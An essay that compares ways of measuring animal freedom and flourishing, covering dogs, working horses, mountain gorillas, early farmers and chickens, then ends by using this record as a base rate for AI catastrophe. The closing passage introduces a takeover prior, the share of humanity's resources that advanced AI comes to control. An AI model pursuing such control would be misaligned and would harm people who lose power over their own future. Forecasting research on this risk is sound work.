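- Self-direction, or positive liberty, means being in control of one's own life. An animal can lack it without meeting any obstacle. If an owner has trained a dog never to leave an unfenced yard, nothing blocks the dog's way out, but the owner's wishes still determine where it goes.
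- Non-domination, or republican liberty, means that nobody has the power to interfere at will. A house cat may come and go all day through a cat flap, but her owner could lock it tonight. Nobody is interfering with her, yet she is dominated.

Self-direction also has a demanding version, which requires that a being be able to reflect on its aims and change them, and a modest one, which requires only that it act on its own wants. Much of the dispute about animals is over whether the modest version has any value in itself.

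### The well-treated pet

Pets are a good test case because many of them, like the contented executive in Hinton's sketch, score high on welfare but low on non-domination. An owner decides when a pet can relieve itself, whether it has company and, often, when it dies. *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (Healey and Pepper, 2025) reports that more than half of all people live in a household with a pet. Britain has 10.6 million dogs and 10.8 million cats, compared with 14.4 million children.

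A dog may have a devoted owner, good food and long walks, and still not be free. If its life lacks nothing, freedom is at most a rough guide to welfare, and someone who already knows how the dog feels would learn nothing more from how free it is. But if something is missing from that life, measuring freedom is useful even for animals that feel very well.

### Cochrane's argument

Cochrane thinks that nothing need be missing. His argument has four steps:

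1. A being has an interest in something only if its life goes better or worse, for the being itself, depending on that thing.
2. Freedom is good in itself only for beings that can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life.
3. Most adult humans can do this, but most animals cannot.
4. So for most animals, freedom is good only as a means to other things, such as pleasure or the avoidance of suffering.

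Cochrane supports the second step with two human cases. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man lives happily without knowing that his life is a television program and that his wife and friends are actors. The other case is a slave whose upbringing has made her want above all to serve her master. The man has pleasure and the slave gets what she wants, but most people think that both would be better off free. Cochrane argues that they are worse off because neither can choose their own aims, even though they don't feel the loss.

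For the third step, he points out that fish, frogs, rats and cats have desires and act on them, but show little sign of being able to think about those desires and revise them. He therefore sees a difference between raising a child to be a gymnast and raising a horse to be a show jumper. The child loses the chance to choose another way of life, but the horse could never have made such a choice, so training harms the horse only if it involves suffering, danger or poor living conditions.

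Cochrane considers two objections to the conclusion. The philosopher Tom Regan argued that animals are autonomous in a weaker sense, because they have preferences and act to satisfy them. Cochrane agrees, but replies that a pet dog can pursue food, comfort and company even while its owner controls its life. A slave, even one treated kindly, cannot plan a life of her own. Other philosophers hold that an animal does well when it lives as its species naturally does. Cochrane answers that living this way may make it a better example of its species without making it better off. Stags naturally fight over mates, for example, but fighting is not good for a stag that loses and is seriously wounded.

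Cochrane allows a possible exception for great apes and for cetaceans, such as whales and dolphins. Some of these animals have learned to communicate with signs or symbols, and there are anecdotes of gorillas expressing regret, which seems to involve judging one's own past behavior. But some experiments suggest that even great apes cannot restrain and modify their immediate desires. Cochrane says he does not know whether these animals are autonomous, but he thinks the possibility is reason enough for states to ban keeping and using them.

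Cochrane's conclusion permits less than it may seem to, because an interest in freedom as a means can be very strong. A hen in a cramped cage, for example, has an urgent interest in getting out. Elephants and polar bears need so much room that close confinement will always harm them. Still, Cochrane would regulate most uses of animals rather than abolish them. He also thinks people may interfere with wild animals if there is compelling evidence that doing so would reduce harm.

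### Whether agency is enough

Several critics reject the second step. The philosopher Valéry Giroux argues that a being needs only agency, the ability to act for itself, to have an interest in liberty, and that a right to be free should protect this interest. Giroux also thinks the relevant liberty is freedom from interference or domination rather than self-mastery, so the ability to reflect on one's aims matters less.

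In the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity*, the philosopher Lori Gruen describes animals storing food, saving tools for later, deceiving rivals, and making and breaking alliances. Members of the same group also choose different foods and companions. Gruen counts this as autonomy and concludes that holding such animals captive is ethically problematic even if they don't suffer. Her examples show that the modest kind of self-direction is widespread. However, Cochrane already accepts that animals make choices but denies that losing those choices is bad for them apart from its effects.

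Gruen adds that captivity can violate an animal's dignity. She quotes a visitor to the Moscow Circus who saw a bear in a frilly apron totter around the ring on its hind legs, pushing a toy baby carriage. Many people would find this degrading even if the bear felt no distress. It is harder to say whether the indignity is bad for the bear, which doesn't know it looks ridiculous, or only reflects badly on the people who arranged it.

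Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, argues more fully that lost choices are bad in themselves. He imagines a horse named Florence, whose ranger plans every minute of her day. The ranger satisfies all her desires, so her life is as pleasant as possible, but Florence never chooses anything. If freedom were only a means to satisfying desires, this arrangement would be ideal, and a ranger who could choose better than Florence would have a duty to impose it.

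Wilcox points out that people would not accept this treatment for humans, even for those who cannot reflect on their lives as a whole. In another of his cases, a severely autistic man decides to sit alone, although he would get more satisfaction from a game of Jenga. His support worker knows that he likes to do as he is told, so she tells him to play. Wilcox thinks she wrongs him even though he enjoys the game. Similarly, Britain's Mental Capacity Act lets carers deprive such a person of liberty only when necessary to keep them alive or prevent serious harm.

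Wilcox explains why such choices matter by comparing living to constructing a building. Someone who plans a whole life is both architect and builder. A being that can't plan can still build, brick by brick, and the result is its own work. Many people who could plan their lives never do, and nobody thinks that others may therefore take over their choices. Wilcox infers that control harms any agent, including an animal, even if the agent feels no worse. He accepts that people may protect animals from serious harm. An owner could stop a dog from eating poison, but should not stop it from eating grass just because grass sometimes gives it mild indigestion.

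The case of the autistic man is a problem for Cochrane, whose account gives no obvious reason to let the man sit alone if he would be happier playing. The case of Florence is less convincing. Wilcox says that if she were free she would form more specific wishes, such as to swim in a certain lake or graze with a certain companion. Readers who feel sorry for her may be thinking of the pleasures she is missing, not of choice itself. Cochrane could also ask why choosing is good for her if it makes no difference to anything she experiences. But he can't claim that every harm is felt, because he thinks the man in *The Truman Show* suffers a harm he doesn't feel. The disagreement is therefore about whether a being must be able to reflect on its life to suffer such a loss.

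Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, leaves open whether freedom is good in itself. He argues that even if it is only a means to other goods, keepers can't ignore it and provide those goods directly, because they often don't know what they are. They can't ask an animal what it wants, and its wants change as it grows up. Rules also apply to many animals with different tastes. One cat may be happy to spend its whole life indoors, but that is no reason to keep every cat inside.

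Schmidt's example of a freer arrangement is Tommy, a dog on the street in Santiago where Schmidt lived as a student. A family fed Tommy and he usually slept at their house, but only when he chose to. He spent his days barking at cars, playing with other dogs and visiting the neighbors. Schmidt thinks this gave Tommy a better chance of a good life than most companion dogs have, though he accepts that safety or happiness can sometimes justify restrictions.

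This is a good answer to Cochrane's practical conclusion, since someone who cares only about how animals feel still has reason to give them choices. But the argument depends largely on the keeper's ignorance. The better a keeper understands an animal, the less reason the keeper has to leave decisions to it, except where having control itself improves the animal's wellbeing.

### Whether animals value control

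Schmidt's evidence that control affects wellbeing is a 1967 experiment by the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. They gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks. Dogs in one group could end the shocks for both groups by pressing a panel, and these dogs recovered quickly. The dogs without control later showed signs of learned helplessness, a state in which an animal makes little effort to escape even when it can. Since the shocks were the same, control must have made the difference.

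Maier and Seligman have since changed their explanation, and now think that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged stress and that experience of control overcomes it. The finding that control protected the dogs still stands. But it concerns animals in pain, and a pet whose owner meets all its needs may have much less use for control.

Other evidence comes from animals that work for food they could get for free. Rats and pigeons will often press a lever or peck a key for food when the same food is in an open dish nearby, a behavior psychologists call contrafreeloading. It may show that animals like to get food by their own efforts, but they could also be checking whether the lever or key still delivers food, or continuing a habit from training. Domestic cats mostly eat the free food.

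Captive elephants often sway or pace for long periods, as do polar bears and some other animals that travel long distances in the wild. Biologists usually treat this behavior as a sign of poor welfare, but it is weak evidence about freedom. A zoo elephant may also lack company or things to do, and the swaying can continue after conditions improve.

A better test would give two animals the same food, space and company at the same times, but only one of them would control when these came. If the animal without control did worse, this would support Schmidt's claim that freedom is a useful means. The test would not settle the dispute between Cochrane and Wilcox, because even if both animals did equally well, Wilcox could say that the animal without control had lost something without feeling the loss.

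### Power that nobody uses

An owner who leaves the cat flap open takes no choice away from the cat, so the arguments about lost choices don't show that the cat is worse off. Schmidt doubts that animals have any reason to care about power that nobody uses. GREEA's *New publication*, a notice from a Canadian research group in environmental and animal ethics, summarizes the philosopher Eze Paez's case for the opposite view. Most animals live on terms that people impose, which republicans would call unfreedom if it happened to humans. Paez argues that non-domination can benefit beings without free will, because the reasons for wanting choices to be free apply to the choices of any sentient agent. This answers one objection to including animals, but it doesn't show what the cat loses while the flap stays open.

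Healey and Pepper answer that power over another individual needs a justification even if it does no harm. They think pets have three complaints against the way people keep them.

Healey and Pepper first argue that people justify their power over pets in the wrong way. Such power is legitimate, they say, only if it serves those subject to it, so an owner's wish for company doesn't justify it. Nor can owners appeal to a pet's need for care, since people created that need by breeding dependent animals. They compare this to a woman who pushes a child into a pond because she wants to direct the rescue. The bystanders must follow her orders to save the child, but her power over them is not legitimate, because she caused the emergency.

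The second complaint is that owners deny pets control over their own bodies and surroundings, which Healey and Pepper consider part of living well. They point out that adults have a right to decide whether to eat a third chocolate bar, even though the decision may be unwise and has nothing to do with their life plans. The third complaint is that pets depend so heavily on their owners that a careless, ignorant or cruel owner puts them at serious risk. Healey and Pepper conclude that there is a strong moral reason to abolish pet-keeping.

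The third complaint is the easiest to accept, but it is about a risk to welfare, which inspections and stricter laws could reduce. The second relies on much the same claim as Wilcox's argument and is open to the same doubts. Only the first would apply fully to a dog whose owner never made a mistake. But Healey and Pepper judge pet-keeping against a world without pets, and today's dogs would not exist in that world. They can reply that a relationship may be illegitimate without leaving anyone worse off, though someone who thinks only harm to the dog matters will not accept this.

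Parents also create dependent beings and then exercise power over them. Healey and Pepper reply that the case for a right to have children doesn't obviously extend to breeding animals, and that parents are supposed to help a child become independent. A twelve-year-old dog, by contrast, depends on its owner about as much as it did as a young adult. Abolishing pet keeping would also require control over animals, since people would probably have to stop pets from breeding, but Healey and Pepper note that keeping pets requires control over their breeding too.

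### Kolodny's challenge and Pettit's reply

Philosophers also disagree about whether non-domination is the right ideal for people. According to Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, someone interferes with a person by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving the person about it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of domination by an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker speak. In Pettit's view, the worker has permission to speak but not freedom of speech.

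Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, objects that this makes freedom impossible. Any group of people could in principle band together and overpower someone. If the mere possibility of interference counts as domination, countless groups dominate everyone all the time. Not even a state can prevent this, because the state has power over people too. Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about subordination, or being beneath another person in a hierarchy. Unequal power becomes subordination only when someone uses it, welcomes it or submits to it.

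Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. An employer who can fire a worker has that power now, even if he never uses it, but strangers who might one day form a gang have no such power yet, because the gang doesn't exist. They would dominate someone only if they could already act together and knew it. For example, if a man walks into a café full of hostile racists, and each customer knows that the others would back an attempt to drive him out, they dominate him even if no one says anything.

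Pettit also argues that Kolodny's alternative sets too low a standard. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well-meaning and perhaps regret his power. Pettit thinks Nora would still be at his mercy.

Pettit writes only about people, but his distinction also applies to animals. An owner who can lock the cat flap dominates the cat, while strangers who might someday conspire to steal her do not. Pettit also holds that an agent dominates only if it knows about its power. So a farmer who drains a marsh without knowing that frogs live there does not dominate them, though he determines what happens to them. A dominant power can therefore ruin a species without dominating it in Pettit's sense.

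His reply answers the objection that domination is everywhere, but it is less successful at showing how much domination matters when interference is very unlikely, especially for an animal that can't understand its position. Kolodny's view doesn't obviously fit animals any better, since he is concerned with how people rank one another. Some animals may show deference, as a dog does when it cowers before its owner, but owners have the same power to lock in a cat that ignores them.

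Among people, the usual remedy for domination is a law that limits the powerful and that citizens can challenge. Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, acknowledge that animals can't challenge the rights people assign them. They report the political theorist Marcel Wissenburg's view that people therefore can't avoid dominating animals, as in a feudal order that may at best be kind. Allen and von Essen think people can overcome this by paying close attention to how particular animals are vulnerable. Britain's Animal Welfare Act limits owners by making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to meet an animal's needs. But other people write and enforce that law, so it reduces an owner's power over a pet without giving the pet any power.

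### Measuring freedom across a species

No single number measures all three kinds of freedom. To measure interference, an observer could compare the space an animal has with the space its species uses when unconfined. If a species usually ranges over 10 square kilometers and an enclosure covers one hectare, the enclosure provides a thousandth of that range. The ratio needs careful interpretation, because wild animals may travel far only when food is scarce. Schmidt notes that an eagle needs more freedom than a cow, and that extra freedom may help an animal most when it has very little.

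One could measure self-direction by recording who decides where an animal goes, what it eats, which animals it lives with and whether it mates. A wild wolf makes most of these decisions, and a pet dog makes few. Combining the answers across a species causes the same problem as averaging welfare. Suppose 1,000 wild birds all choose their own mates, and breeders then raise 9,000 birds that do not. The share of birds choosing their own mates falls from 100 percent to 10 percent, although no wild bird has lost anything. Reporting the number of free animals alongside the share would make this clear.

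Non-domination is harder to observe because it concerns what others could do. The political theorist Robert Goodin used four warning signs to identify dangerous kinds of dependence between people. Healey and Pepper apply these signs to pets, and the table extends them to Tommy and wild junglefowl.

| Warning sign | Pet dog | Tommy | Wild junglefowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side has much more power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
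| The animal needs what the other side provides | Yes | Partly | Not for food, but people could clear its forest |
| It has no other source | Usually | Unclear | It finds its own food, but may have no other forest |
| The other side can withhold it at will | Largely, within the law | The family could stop feeding him | Depends on who controls the forest |

Tommy has far more freedom of movement than most pets, but he may be no better protected from human power. A city could quickly end his way of life by impounding strays. The junglefowl directs its own life, but it too may be dominated if a landowner or government knows it is there and can clear the forest at will.

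In a related idea, conservationists call a species conservation-dependent if it would decline once people stopped managing or protecting it. The IUCN's Green Status assessments include an estimate of how much worse off a species would be in ten years without conservation. Such dependence is easier to estimate than domination and can apply to a whole species. Commercial broilers, which depend on people entirely, would get the worst possible score on a similar test.

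But dependence can be misleading as a measure of freedom. Suppose rangers protect 1,000 rhinoceroses from poachers. Without the rangers, 400 would be left in ten years, but with neither rangers nor poaching, there would be 1,500. The species depends on people for 60 percent of its present numbers, but only because other people are killing it. A species can also be independent without being free. Feral pigs do well without human help, but in many places people are allowed to shoot them on sight.

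## Dogs, horses, gorillas and early farmers on all five measures

Enough evidence survives to compare dogs, American working horses, mountain gorillas and the first human farmers on all five measures. The farmers are included because their numbers grew while their health seems to have worsened, even though no other species controlled them and nobody was breeding them for a purpose.

### Dogs and wolves

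Nobody knows exactly how many dogs there are. Gompper, in *One billion dogs?*, combined hundreds of local estimates, extrapolated them to larger regions and got 986,913,500, a figure he calls undoubtedly inexact. *Stepping up dog population management to achieve rabies elimination*, from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), gives more than 700 million. Harari's 400 million now looks too low. His figure of 200,000 wolves is also old and round, but using it gives between 3,500 and 5,000 dogs for every wolf.

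A billion dogs weigh about as much as all the wild land mammals in the world. If wolves average 40 kilograms each, they weigh about 8,000 tonnes in total.

Wolves have lost about a third of their original range, mainly because people killed them to protect livestock. *Humanity's Best Friend* adds that growing dog populations may have contributed to the wolf's disappearance from places such as Japan and the British Isles. It cites Zeuner, who described five stages of domestication, ending with the persecution or extermination of the wild ancestor. Wolves have so far survived that stage, but the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, went extinct.

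Dogs have therefore done far better than wolves by count, biomass and lineage. It is harder to say whether they live well, because about three-quarters of all dogs roam freely, according to WOAH. That makes 525 to 740 million animals. Some have owners who let them out, and people often feed those without owners. But roaming dogs catch diseases, including rabies, and are hit by cars. Many also die very young, as most wild animals do.

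Large numbers of dogs can also reduce people's goodwill toward them. Dog Welfare Project's *Street Dogs* describes a comparison of Bulgaria, Italy and Ukraine in which Italians, who meet the fewest street dogs, viewed them most favorably.

Some pampered dogs suffer too, because of how people have bred them. Hinton's interviewer owns a French bulldog, a breed whose flat face often comes with a narrowed airway, so many struggle to breathe in hot weather or after a short run. English bulldogs have such large heads that vets deliver most of their pups by caesarean section. Breeders also mate pedigree dogs within a closed group, which makes a pup more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. The inbreeding coefficient is the chance that both copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. Genetic surveys put the average for pedigree breeds at around 25 percent, about the same as for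 the pups of a brother and sister.

Some dogs live well, but many do not. Care and freedom also tend to go to different dogs. A street dog, for example, can go where it likes but may have no one to treat a broken leg.

### Working horses in the United States

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules at their peak in the late 1910s, roughly one for every four people. Then tractors and trucks took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. The horse industry's own survey put the number of horses at about 6.6 million in 2023, most of them for riding, racing and showing. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the older ones include mules and leave out horses kept in towns. At 500 kilograms an animal, biomass fell from about 13 million tonnes at the peak to just over 3 million in 2023.

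Horse numbers fell by an average of about 5 percent a year between their peak and 1960. If horses live for 20 years, about one in twenty dies each year, so a herd could shrink at nearly that rate if owners stopped breeding replacements. Such a decline need not hurt any horse, but this one hurt some, because dealers sold many surplus horses for slaughter, and in the 1920s and 1930s packers canned horsemeat as dog food.

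City horses seem to have had hard lives before engines replaced them. In 1872 an influenza epidemic spread through crowded stables across North America and stopped much of the street traffic. New York removed some 15,000 dead horses from its streets in 1880. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which Henry Bergh founded in 1866, spent much of its early effort on overloaded and beaten cart horses.

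Most working horses lived on farms, though, where the work was seasonal. Farm surveys of the period found that a typical horse worked about 1,000 hours a year, or less than three hours a day on average. Nobody measured how these animals felt, and reports of cruelty describe the worst cases. The average horse probably lives better today, since few now do heavy hauling, but the evidence is indirect. But horses are herd animals, and many now spend most of the day alone in a stall.

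The horse lineage was never in danger, although several heavy draft breeds became rare. Freedom hardly changed, since owners still decide where a horse lives, what it does and whether it breeds. The horse's wild ancestor is extinct, so domestic horses can be compared only with feral herds descended from domestic stock.

A reader's comment under Slow Boring's *The domestication of people and animals* predicts that if people gave up meat, cattle would follow the same path as horses, with far fewer animals living much better. The fall in numbers seems almost certain, but the improvement in their lives seems less so, because people also kept horses for companionship and sport, and few want a cow for either.

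### Mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas live in only two places, the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the Bwindi forest in Uganda. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that there were fewer than 620 in the 1980s. The current total is 1,063, about 70 percent more. It combines a 2015 count in the Virungas with a 2018 count of 459 at Bwindi, according to IGCP (2025), the coalition leading a new Bwindi survey. That leaves 604 for the Virungas. The new survey's result was still pending in October 2026, when Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) quoted a Ugandan wildlife official saying that preliminary data showed growth.

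*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) examines how the Virunga population recovered from its low point of 254 in 1981. Rangers patrolled the whole forest, but only some gorilla groups also received what the researchers call extreme conservation. Conservation workers had habituated these groups, or accustomed them to people. A team guarded each habituated group throughout the day, and vets treated life-threatening injuries and illnesses.

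Between 1967 and 2008, habituated gorilla groups grew by 4.1 percent a year, after adjusting for gorillas that moved between groups, while unhabituated groups shrank by 0.7 percent a year. At those rates, a population of 100 gorillas would become about 390 after 34 years if habituated and about 79 if not.

The vets had treated 112 cases. If all of those gorillas had died, growth in the habituated groups would have been 2.2 percent, so veterinary care accounts for at most 1.9 of the 4.8 percentage points between the two rates, or about 40 percent. The researchers credit most of the rest to protection from poachers. The groups weren't randomly assigned to treatment, so other differences could have contributed, but food supply, group size and chance explained little of the gap.

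This protection takes a lot of people. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometers, over 20 times the global average. That comes to at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas across the 450 square kilometers of gorilla habitat. The staff removed more than 1,500 snares a year. Tourism paid for much of the work, and visitors to Rwanda's habituated gorilla groups brought in about $8 million in 2008.

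The evidence on the gorillas' welfare is mixed. Vets treated 42 snare wounds, and all but one of the wounded gorillas survived. But contact with people exposes gorillas to human diseases, and the forest has not grown along with the population. *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla* reports that encounters between groups, which can cause serious injuries or the death of an infant, have become up to six times as common in some areas. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif mountain gorilla* found heavier infections with one type of parasitic worm where gorillas live at higher densities. Population growth may therefore be making life worse for some gorillas.

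Infanticide by male mountain gorillas is rarer than researchers first thought. In *Impact of Male Infanticide on the Social Structure of Mountain Gorillas*, clear cases made up 11 percent of infant deaths, compared with 37 percent in an early assessment based on only 50 births. Males tend to kill infants after a group's dominant male dies, and fewer dominant males have been dying. This may be partly because they are protected from poachers, so that protection may have indirectly saved infants too.

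Mountain gorillas score well on freedom. They choose their own food, mates and companions, although guards follow the habituated groups all day and people set the boundaries of the forest. The survival of their lineage is much less secure. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse without continued protection.

### The health of early farmers

People began farming about 12,000 years ago. Slow Boring quotes the economist Brad DeLong's estimate that the human population grew from about 2 million in 8000 BC to 1.3 billion in 1870. At 50 kilograms a person, total body mass rose from 100,000 tonnes to 65 million. DeLong thinks living standards outside the upper classes were not much higher in 1870 than in 8000 BC.

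Higher birth rates seem to have driven the growth. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an estimate, from cemetery data, that women in the Levant went from having an average of 4.5 children to 10. This can't have lasted long without very high child mortality. If half of ten children lived to become parents, each generation would be two and a half times as large as the last, whereas DeLong's totals imply growth of less than 2 percent per generation. The same article gives an average life expectancy of 21.6 years for hunter-gatherers and 24.9 for agriculturalists, a difference that is not statistically significant, which makes a lasting surge in child deaths less likely.

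The case that farming made people less healthy rests on bones and teeth. Children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults, and early farmers in many regions were shorter than the foragers before them. But the farmers who moved into Europe may also have had genes for shorter bodies. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022) by comparing the height of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the height predicted from each person's DNA.

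Relative to that prediction, early farmers were 3.82 centimeters shorter than people who lived before farming. Adjusting for ancestry as well reduced the gap to 2.82 centimeters. A gap that large would appear about one time in eight if farming had made no difference. The test was also weak, because only 23 of the skeletons dated from before farming and the genetic scores explained just 8 percent of the variation in height.

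Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, challenge the idea of a general decline. They measured 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that people in some regions had become smaller before farming began. In China and the Levant, where people domesticated local species over a long period, body size stayed fairly stable after the change to farming. In Central and Northern Europe, people later grew taller, at about the time the ability to digest milk as an adult was spreading. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, describe the pattern in Central and Southeast Europe as impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

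Signs of disease point more consistently to worse health. *Life History Transitions* cites a review that found that tuberculosis, tooth decay, gum disease and a group of infections related to syphilis all became more common. Illness or hunger in childhood can leave bands of thin enamel on the teeth. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites research in the Nile Basin in which the share of people with such defects rose from about 40 to 70 percent when farming began.

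Even this evidence can be read in opposite ways because of what archaeologists call the osteological paradox. Suppose an infection strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the weaker village, 80 die before the disease marks their bones, and 20 survive with marks. In the healthier village, 10 die and 90 survive with marks. An archaeologist who dug up both groups would find far more marked skeletons from the healthier village. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, note that many researchers mention this problem but still interpret lesions in the traditional way.

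Researchers can learn what a skeletal lesion means by looking for it in living people. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, examined skull scans of 375 older adults among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Porous bone in the eye sockets was associated with signs of a weaker immune system and a higher risk of tuberculosis, though only 23 people had it. Neither this condition nor porous bone elsewhere on the skull predicted anemia, which archaeologists have often inferred from both.

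Farming probably brought more disease in many places, but the evidence doesn't show a uniform decline in health. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a pattern that varies by region, with little difference between foragers and farmers in many of them. Shorter bodies may also partly reflect a shift of energy from growth to childbearing, and skeletons can't show whether people were happy.

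Freedom is harder still to judge. Farmers tied themselves to fields and a few crops, so they had less to fall back on when a harvest failed, and early states eventually took control of part of what they grew. As for lineage, ancient DNA shows that farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe, had more children than the hunter-gatherers there and largely displaced them.

### Why the measures separate

A keeper breeds animals for its own purposes, which may have little to do with how the animals feel. Early herders and growers favored traits that increased yield, such as larger grains and more fertile livestock. They also needed animals and crops that were less able to defend themselves, because people now protected them. Breeders of broiler chickens and bulldogs took this kind of selection further.

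Crowding hens makes their lives worse, but it can also increase their number by lowering the cost of keeping each one. If a farmer can spend $1,000 a month on hens and each costs $2 to keep, he can have 500. If crowding cuts the cost to $1, he can have 1,000. Slow Boring explains the spread of battery cages this way. Some changes could raise both welfare and numbers, such as a switch to slower-growing broilers.

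Early farmers had no keeper, but they too could become numerous because each person could be fed from little land. Hunter-gatherers rarely exceeded one person per square mile, while good farmland could feed a hundred or more. A farming village could therefore outnumber its neighbors and take their land, so farming could spread even if farmers were sicker and nobody preferred their way of life.

Horses lost most of their numbers when people no longer needed them for work that engines did more cheaply, and people kept the rest for other reasons. People's use for gorillas happens to suit the animals, because tourists pay to see them healthy and in a forest. The people who profit from this therefore have a reason to protect both the gorillas' health and their way of life. That reason would weaken if war kept tourists away, which is why money from charities has been critical during past conflicts.

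### The five cases side by side

The table scores each case from 0 to 10 on every measure, relative to the baseline in the left-hand column. The scores are rough judgments, and a reader could reasonably change many of them by a point or two.

| Case and baseline | Count | Biomass | Welfare | Freedom | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, compared with wolves | 700 million to 1 billion, against 200,000 (10) | 20 million tonnes, against 8,000 (10) | Ranges from excellent to very poor (5) | Little for pets, more for street dogs (4) | Secure (10) |
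| US horses today, compared with the 1910s | 6.6 million, against 26 million (3) | 3 million tonnes, against 13 million (3) | Less heavy work, but often isolated (6) | Owners decide almost everything (2) | Secure, though some breeds are rare (10) |
| Mountain gorillas, compared with full recovery | Just over 1,000 (2) | About 100 tonnes (2) | Veterinary care, but more crowding (6) | Mostly direct their own lives (8) | Depends on protection (5) |
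| Early farmers, compared with foragers | Far more people (9) | Far more (9) | More disease in many places (3) | Tied to fields and crops (5) | Displaced many foragers (10) |
| Chickens, compared with wild junglefowl | Most of 27 billion poultry (10) | Most of 30 million tonnes (10) | Mostly short and painful lives (1) | Almost none (1) | Secure while people breed them (8) |

### Ranking without weights

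The most cautious way to combine the measures is to rank one case above another only if it does at least as well on all five and better on at least one. This uses only the order within each column, so it doesn't matter whether a gorilla's freedom is scored 7 or 8.

The method also settles only one of the ten possible comparisons among the five cases, placing dogs above chickens. Even that result depends on scoring each species against its wild relatives. There are many more chickens than dogs, so if the method used raw counts, neither would rank above the other. It can't rank gorillas against chickens either, although most people would have a firm view about which they would rather be.

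### Weighted indices

To rank every case, one can give each measure a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and add up the results:

index = sum over all measures of (weight × score)

The table below weights the five measures in three ways. The first column of results weights them all equally. The second treats count and biomass as a single measure of abundance and gives equal weight to abundance, welfare, freedom and lineage. The third puts half the weight on welfare and divides the rest equally among the other four measures.

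| Case | Five equal weights | Abundance counted once | Half the weight on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 7.80 | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| Early farmers | 7.20 | 6.75 | 5.63 |
| Chickens | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.13 |
| US horses | 4.80 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Mountain gorillas | 4.60 | 5.25 | 5.13 |

Chickens score well above gorillas when all five measures have equal weight. But count and biomass mostly rise and fall together in these cases, so listing them separately gives abundance two-fifths of the total weight. Counting abundance only once puts gorillas ahead, though raising the chickens' lineage score from 8 to 10 would reverse the order again.

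The choice of baseline can have the same effect. If the baseline is the low point of the 1980s, gorillas might score 8 instead of 2 for count and biomass. With the five measures weighted equally, their average would then be 7.0, ahead of the chickens' 6.0.

Adding scores also lets a huge population make up for a miserable life, but multiplying them limits this. Multiplying each case's five scores and taking the fifth root gives gorillas 3.9 and chickens 3.8, even with equal weights. A score of zero on any measure would make the whole index zero.

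Conservationists already use an index of this general kind. The IUCN's Green Status rates how close a species is to full recovery, based on whether its populations are viable, how much of its historical range it occupies and whether it still plays its ecological role. Senckenberg reports a score of 25 percent for mountain gorillas and 15 percent for Grauer's gorillas, their lowland relatives in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Grauer's gorillas number a little under 7,000, several times as many as mountain gorillas, but they have declined by about 60 percent in 20 years. The index is useful partly because its components all concern recovery. It leaves out welfare and freedom, so conservationists don't have to weigh either against population size.

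### Minimum thresholds

Another approach is to set a minimum score for each measure and check whether a case meets all of them. A high score on one measure then can't make up for a very low score on another. With a minimum of 3, dogs and early farmers pass, and the other three cases fail. Only dogs pass with a minimum of 4, and nothing passes with a minimum of 5, because dogs score 4 for freedom. The result depends on the minimum chosen, much as an index depends on its weights.

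Some minimums, though, are better justified than a number on a ten-point scale. Biologists can estimate how many animals a population needs to avoid inbreeding and survive a bad year. For welfare, the natural minimum is a life worth living, although it is hard to say where that begins. Freedom has no equally obvious cutoff, and someone who agrees with Cochrane would not set one for most animals.

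Thresholds also don't measure how badly a case fails. Gorillas and chickens both fall short at 3, gorillas because there are so few of them and chickens because of how they live. Those failures call for different remedies, so it is more useful to report which minimum a species misses than only that it failed.

For welfare, it makes more sense to apply the minimum to each animal than to the average. Suppose 60 dogs in a town of 100 score 8 and the other 40 score 0.5. The average is 5, which is above a minimum of 3, but 40 dogs are far below it.

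## How the choice of measure changes the base rate for AI catastrophe

A forecaster who wants a base rate from the animal record has to decide what counts as a bad outcome. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to derive such a rate. Freitas-Groff was looking for priors, the probabilities one starts from before weighing evidence specific to a case, and his case was artificial general intelligence (AGI) more capable than people.

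He estimated priors for human extinction and for what he calls takeover, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. The extinction prior doesn't cover permanent disempowerment. The takeover prior can include futures in which AI controls much of those resources and people benefit from it.

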